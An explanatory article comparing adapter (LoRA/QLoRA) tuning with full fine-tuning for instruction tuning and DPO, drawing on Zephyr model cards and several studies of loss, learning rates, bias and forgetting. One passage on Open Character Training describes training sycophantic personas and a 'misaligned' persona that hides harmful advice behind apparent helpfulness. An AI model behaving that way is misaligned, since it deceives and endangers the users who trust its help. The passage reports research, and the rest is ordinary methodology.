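A configuration file from a user who trained a Falcon3 model under the recipe's name gives indirect evidence of the adapter's size. It sets rank 128 and α = 128, with adapters on all seven linear layers of each block (four in attention and three in the feed-forward part). On Mistral 7B, these settings would give 336 million trained parameters, or 4.6 percent of the model, about twice Guanaco's share. The guide *DPO scripts*, by another team that adapted the handbook's recipe, uses rank 16, but a comment in it lists 256 as the best value.

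### Comparing the model cards

The model cards for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* and *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* both report DPO loss, reward margin and accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The full run did better on all three, with a loss of 0.504 against 0.547 for the QLoRA run, a margin of 1.00 against 0.66, and an accuracy of 75.4 against 74.2 percent.

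Users have since repeated both recipes. The table also includes one rerun of full fine-tuning, with a different random seed, and two reruns of QLoRA. One QLoRA rerun used three GPUs. The other is the one with the Mistral metadata, and its batch size implies that it used a single GPU. The last two rows show the rewards divided by β.

| | QLoRA, published | Full, published | Full, rerun | QLoRA, three GPUs | QLoRA, one GPU |
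|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pairs per update | 64 | 128 | 128 | 12 | 16 |
| Updates (approximate) | 950 | 480 | 480 | 5,100 | 3,800 |
| DPO loss | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.486 |
| Margin | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Accuracy (%) | 74.2 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| Change in chosen answers (nats) | −86 | −105 | −105 | −286 | −281 |
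| Change in rejected answers (nats) | −153 | −205 | −199 | −393 | −391 |

In all five runs, the chosen answers became less likely. On the published QLoRA card, the average chosen reward is −0.861. Dividing the rewards by 0.01 shows that the chosen answers lost an average of 86 nats of log-probability, while the rejected ones lost 153. These losses are summed over whole answers, so in an answer of 300 tokens, a loss of 86 nats would mean that the probability of each token fell by about a quarter on average. The model has learned to prefer the chosen answers to the rejected ones, but it has also become less likely to write either. The rewards don't measure what it writes instead, which could be better or worse than both.

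The two published runs are not a controlled comparison of QLoRA and full fine-tuning. The QLoRA run had half the batch size, a 4-bit base model and a learning rate ten times as high, though adapters generally need a higher rate. It also started from a different instruction-tuned model. Subtracting the change due to DPO from the log-probabilities on the model cards gives the chosen answers an average of −250 under the QLoRA run's reference model and −263 under the full fine-tuning run's. If both cards cover the same pairs, the two reference models differed by an average of 13 nats per chosen answer before DPO began.

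The accuracy gap between the full model and the QLoRA model is too small to show which is better. Every accuracy figure on the two published cards is a multiple of 1/256, whereas those from the single-GPU rerun are multiples of 1/2,000. The software probably logged rewards and accuracy from only one of the eight GPUs, which had processed 256 of the 2,000 test pairs. If so, the full model ranked 193 pairs correctly and the QLoRA model 190. With 256 pairs, each figure has a standard error of almost three percentage points.

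The loss is more reliable because the trainer averages it over all GPUs, and the two full runs differ by less than 0.002. The published QLoRA adapter has a clearly higher loss than the full runs, but the QLoRA reruns in the table have a lower loss than either. Two other replications, one starting from a merged instruction-tuned model and the other *r-zephyr-7b-beta-qlora*, ended with losses of 0.494 and 0.523. The QLoRA runs therefore vary by more than the gap between the two published models.

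Batch size probably explains much of the spread. The reruns in the table used the same learning rate as the published adapter but smaller batches, so they made four to five times as many updates. With the same β, they moved further from the reference model, about 3.3 times as far on the chosen answers and 2.6 times as far on the rejected ones. The published adapter may have had too few updates.

This affects anyone who follows the recipe on one GPU. In *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, a forum user quotes settings from a Hugging Face workshop that accumulate gradients over four batches before each update. With four pairs per batch, one GPU processes 16 pairs per update, as in the single-GPU rerun. The user would get a model closer to that rerun than to the published adapter.

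Even the loss is a poor guide to which model is the better assistant. Tunstall and colleagues found that the original Zephyr overfitted strongly after one epoch of DPO, yet its chat scores continued to improve. The two published model cards include no MT-Bench or AlpacaEval scores, and their "Intended uses & limitations" sections contain only the placeholder "More information needed".

### Training personas with adapters

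Developers have since used DPO with adapters for more specific goals than general helpfulness. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained assistants with distinct personalities from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a short constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". The personas included humorous, loving and sycophantic assistants, and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice behind apparent helpfulness.

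Maiya and colleagues built their preference pairs without ratings. For each prompt, the chosen answer came from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, with the constitution in its instructions, and the rejected answer came from the small model without the constitution. They then ran DPO at β = 0.1 with rank-64 adapters, adding a loss term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answers. This term counteracts the decline in that probability seen in the Zephyr runs.

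The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and a second round of supervised training used these texts. This reverses Zephyr's order, which is possible because all three models were already instruction-tuned. Maiya and colleagues merged the adapters from the two stages and released the 33 merged adapters, one for each combination of model and persona, on the Hub with the training data.

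To measure the change, they told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, and had GLM 4.5 Air guess the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 of these judgments to calculate Elo ratings for about 150 traits. Training raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so models from different companies came to have similar preferences. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the chosen answers in the training data, and it may recognize traits more easily when another model expresses them in GLM's style.

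The trained personas also held up better than personas created through instructions alone when given prompts designed to break them, and the models lost little or no performance on common capability benchmarks. Maiya and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results show that adapters are enough for this kind of change, but not whether full fine-tuning would have produced a stronger effect.

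## How adapter tuning compares with full fine-tuning

To test whether adapter tuning produces worse models than full fine-tuning, researchers train the same base model on the same data with each method. The first such comparisons gave conflicting results. Later work suggests that this was partly because of the adapter settings.

### Early comparisons

Dettmers and colleagues tested QLoRA on T5, an older family of models from Google, and scored the answers by their word overlap with reference answers. At four sizes from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, QLoRA scored 0.4 or 0.5 points higher than their own full fine-tuning runs. At 11 billion parameters, QLoRA scored 60.9, and the only full fine-tuning result they had for comparison was a published score of 62.0. LoRA on a 16-bit copy of the model scored 60.7, so 4-bit storage did not cause the gap.

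*QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca data. It retuned the full fine-tuning baseline after finding that Stanford's original settings were poorly tuned. LoRA matched this baseline when adapters were applied to every linear layer, but not when they were applied only to the query and value matrices, which is still PEFT's default. The adapters' rank made no difference.

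The QLoRA paper has no full fine-tuning baseline for the 33- and 65-billion-parameter models. It compares QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA instead. Across four sizes of LLaMA, QLoRA averaged 53.1 percent on MMLU and 16-bit LoRA averaged 53.0 percent. This is good evidence that 4-bit storage does not lower MMLU scores. But the paper's claim to preserve full fine-tuning performance at 65 billion parameters also assumes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning at that size, which nobody had tested.

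MMLU does not test whether a model can write whole answers, as a chat assistant must. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared full fine-tuning with QLoRA by training Llama 2 both ways on about 326,000 instruction examples, and its evaluation included open-ended chat.

| | 7B full | 7B QLoRA | 13B full | 13B QLoRA | 70B full | 70B QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
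| AlpacaEval (chat, % wins) | 73.9 | 56.1 | 78.9 | 65.6 | 86.6 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 34.0 | 20.5 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 73.0 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval (programming, ten tries) | 36.9 | 31.7 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 68.5 | 66.9 |
| MMLU (exam) | 50.4 | 48.8 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 | 45.7 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 | 49.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
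| TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | 40.8 or 50.2 | 44.6 | 55.8 | 55.2 | 62.2 | 58.4 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 7.0 | 14.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

QLoRA and full fine-tuning had similar scores on MMLU. On chat, QLoRA scored 18 points lower at 7B and 8 points lower at 70B, and it also scored clearly lower on mathematics. The gap in the overall average shrank as model size increased.

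The paper gives two TruthfulQA scores for the fully fine-tuned 7B model. The lower one, 40.8, matches the score of a model trained on an older dataset, so it is probably a copying error. Using the higher score, the gap in overall average between full fine-tuning and adapter tuning is 6.5 points at 7B, compared with 3.6 at 13B and 1.4 at 70B.

This compares two training recipes more than two methods. The QLoRA runs made five passes through the data, compared with two for full fine-tuning, and cut texts off at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. Their learning rate was only five times that of full fine-tuning at 7B and 13B, and ten times at 70B, where the performance gap was smallest. Ivison and colleagues chose these settings in smaller experiments as the best that fit their computing budget, but the learning rate was too low by the standards of later studies.

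### What an adapter needs to keep up

Two years later, Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate separately for full fine-tuning and for each LoRA rank from 1 to 512. They used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and two large datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. They measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to the answers in the data.

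In Thinking Machines' experiments, the loss with high-rank adapters fell along almost the same curve as with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed the curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling after that, but more slowly. Thinking Machines concluded that LoRA performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets if it meets a few conditions.

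One condition is that the adapters cover all layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-128 adapters on only the feed-forward layers beat rank-256 adapters on only the attention layers, although both had about 240 to 250 million trained parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further gain. Early projects that followed the original LoRA paper's recommendation to adapt only the attention layers were therefore adapting the less useful layers.

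The adapter also needs enough capacity for the data. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical text dataset contains at most about 1 bit of new information per token. Ivison and colleagues' 7B adapter had about 160 million trained values, as many as Guanaco 7B's, so it could store roughly 320 million bits. Their dataset has about 358 million tokens, which would put the adapter near its limit. This estimate is rough because it includes the prompts as well as the answers and assumes the model memorizes the data, which takes more capacity than learning from it. By the same estimate, Guanaco's 9,209 conversations were far too few to fill its adapter.

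In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines suspects that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a user with one GPU is unlikely to notice the gap.

The last condition, and the easiest to get wrong, is the learning rate. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 steps, the preliminary estimate is 15 times. Because B starts at zero, an adapter in effect learns slowly at first and speeds up as B grows, and a short run ends before it can make up for the slow start. No good theory yet explains why the ratio is about ten in longer runs.

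### Slightly worse every time

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Working at the company Baseten, they trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four customer datasets. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. They used two batch sizes and compared the best LoRA run with the best full fine-tuning run for each of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and batch size. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss (the loss on held-out answers) in every comparison.

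LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning, achieving a median of 98 percent of its improvement over the untuned model. At standard settings, the mean gap was 0.008 nats per token for the smallest model and 0.003 for the largest. With a gap of 0.003 nats, the LoRA model gives each token of the reference answer a probability about 0.3 percent lower, on average, than the fully fine-tuned model does. Over a 300-token answer this adds up to 0.9 nats, whereas DPO changed the log-probability of whole answers by about 100 nats or more in most of the Zephyr runs.

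"LoRA matches full fine-tuning" and "LoRA is always slightly worse" can therefore both be true. Thinking Machines compared learning curves, where a difference of a few thousandths of a nat is hard to see, and with their smallest model LoRA did better on one dataset and worse on the other. O'Neill and colleagues paired the runs and checked which was lower, which can detect a very small difference if it is always in the same direction. The 72 comparisons share models and datasets, so they are not independent, but such a uniform result is unlikely to be due to chance.

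A bigger adapter would probably not close the gap. O'Neill and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on two datasets and found that rank 8 was clearly too small, while going from rank 64 to 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 nats or not at all. They did not retune the learning rate for each rank, so a rank-128 adapter with its own tuned rate might do slightly better.

The two groups also found different ratios between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the Baseten runs, the best rate was about 0.001 for LoRA at every model size and about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 33, compared with 10 for Thinking Machines. The results conflict less than these figures suggest, because O'Neill and colleagues tried rates about a factor of three apart, which makes 10 and 33 neighboring steps in their search, and the loss changes little near the best rate. At the batch sizes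 they used for both methods, their runs had only about 80 or 310 updates, and short runs favor a higher ratio. They also lowered the learning rate gradually during each run, whereas Thinking Machines kept it constant. In the Baseten tests, LoRA at 0.001 did noticeably worse with a constant rate, but at 0.0003 the schedule made almost no difference.

For instruction tuning, a user can start with a LoRA learning rate ten times a known full fine-tuning rate and then try thirty times. Going higher is risky, since all 38 Baseten runs that failed to improve on the untuned model were LoRA runs at a learning rate of 0.003.

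### Lower loss and better answers

Validation loss is precise and takes little compute, but it does not measure how good a model's answers are. It weights every token equally, so an unexpected synonym can raise the loss as much as a wrong fact. It also reflects how well the model predicts someone else's answer, while users see only the answers the model writes.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether models with lower loss give better answers by having GPT-5.5 grade answers from 224 fine-tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models. Among versions with the same base model, dataset and training method, those with lower loss usually got better grades. The rank correlations between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would be perfect agreement. This relationship did not hold across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of the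 same size on some of the tasks, but their answers got lower grades.

With longer training, the loss and the grades diverged even within one model. The loss reached its minimum after about two passes through the data and then rose, by 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks after eight passes, while the grades stayed level or improved. This is probably because an overtrained model becomes too confident in its own wording. That raises the loss sharply whenever the reference answer uses other words, though the model's answer may be just as good. Zephyr's chat scores likewise kept rising after it had begun to overfit.

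In the same experiment, LoRA's small disadvantage disappeared. With the same model, task and number of training passes, the LoRA versions were graded at least as highly as the fully fine-tuned ones, and clearly higher on one task, property leasing. But Baseten had built the training data by revising answers until they passed the same kind of grading, so the grades measure how well a model learned a narrow and consistent task. They are weaker evidence about open-ended chat, where Ivison and colleagues had found QLoRA's largest deficit. Nobody in these studies repeated that chat comparison with a better learning rate.

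### Preference tuning

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) compared adapter tuning with full fine-tuning for DPO as a side check in *BA-DPO*, a study of biased raters. They added signatures to pairs of answers and simulated 60 annotators, most of whom favored answers signed with women's names and names common among Black Americans. Before DPO, the model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, gave the favored names about half the probability in each case. A good method would have left that share unchanged, because a name has nothing to do with the quality of an answer.

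| Training | Learning rate | Women's names (%) | Black-coded names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | none | 49.8 | 51.7 |
| Full DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| LoRA DPO, 10 times the rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| LoRA DPO, 40 times the rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.6 | 99.8 |

At ten times the learning rate, which is also the ratio between the two published Zephyr runs, LoRA closely reproduced the results of full DPO, including the bias. It also moved the model about as far from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.038 per token compared with 0.037 for full DPO. At forty times the rate, LoRA overshot. The change looks small in percentages, but the odds in favor of a woman's name rose from about 20 to 1 to about 250 to 1, compared with 27 to 1 for full DPO. Ferrara and colleagues ran each setting only once, with rank-32 adapters on a very small model, so the check is useful for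 calibration but doesn't prove that LoRA matches full DPO in general.

A larger model gave a similar result on political opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. They varied the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100 percent and found that models exaggerated any imbalance in the data. For example, when 60 percent of the answers were Democratic, a Llama 3.1 8B trained with LoRA gave the Democratic answer on 72 percent of the questions where it gave either party's answer. When the first training stage used balanced data and DPO then used a 60 percent mixture, the figure was 75 percent.

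They repeated the experiment on Qwen3 4B with full fine-tuning, at a tenth of the LoRA learning rate, to see whether LoRA was responsible. Both methods exaggerated the imbalance, and full fine-tuning did so more on average. This doesn't show that LoRA is fairer, because they tried only one learning rate for each method and stage, and in the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues a higher rate pushed LoRA's bias above that of full DPO.

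Reinforcement learning seems to need much less capacity than either adapter tuning or full fine-tuning provides. When Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, even rank-1 adapters matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the rewards contain. The model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, and each attempt was marked right or wrong, so the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million trained values.

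The argument for such small adapters may not extend to DPO, even though a preference label is also a single bit, because it depends on who wrote the answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and only the reward gives it information it could not have produced itself. In DPO, the answers usually come from other models. Each pair contains hundreds of tokens of new text, and the loss changes the probability of all of them, so the adapter has to learn more than the label. Thinking Machines warn that their count may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms they used.

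### Forgetting, toxicity and truthfulness

Two models with the same score on the task they were trained for can still differ in other ways. A rank-64 adapter can change a layer's output in at most 64 independent directions, while full fine-tuning has no such limit. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), cited by O'Neill and colleagues, found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning have 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. It also concluded that LoRA's limits protect what the model already knows.

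Ivison and colleagues found that QLoRA preserved more of Llama 2's ability to answer questions in languages other than English than full fine-tuning did, but the QLoRA models also learned less about chat. The training data was mostly English, and both methods lowered scores on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark. At 70B, the untuned model scored 62.6, the QLoRA model 60.9, and the fully fine-tuned model 53.6. QLoRA also lost less at the two smaller sizes. Some of this protection may have come from a low learning rate, which kept the model closer to where it started.

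LoRA no longer preserved general abilities better than full fine-tuning once the learning rates were better tuned. O'Neill and colleagues tested their models on IFEval, a general instruction-following benchmark unrelated to the customers' tasks. The untuned 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78. Fine-tuning lowered the score, further passes through the data often lowered it more, and LoRA lost about as much as full fine-tuning. In the worst case they describe, a fully fine-tuned Qwen3 8B fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight, with no sign of the decline in its grades on its own task. Someone who wants to preserve a model's general abilities should therefore limit the number of passes rather than rely on LoRA.

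Further tuning, with or without adapters, can also weaken a model's existing safety training. IFEval does not measure this, and Ivison and colleagues started from Llama 2 base models, which had no safety training to weaken.

The experiment does show how much each method improved two safety-related qualities. In the ToxiGen test, the models responded to prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier judged the responses. The untuned models produced toxic text 77 to 86 percent of the time. Both methods removed most of it, although at 7B the QLoRA model was toxic twice as often as the fully fine-tuned one. At 13B and 70B, QLoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning.

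TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. If 50.2 is the correct score for the fully fine-tuned 7B model, the QLoRA models scored lower at all three sizes, by 5.6, 0.6 and 3.8 points. The mismatched settings affect these scores as much as they affect the chat scores, so the differences cannot show that adapters are worse for honesty. Ivison and colleagues did not test refusals, and they trained no QLoRA models with DPO because the instruction-tuned ones had already underperformed.
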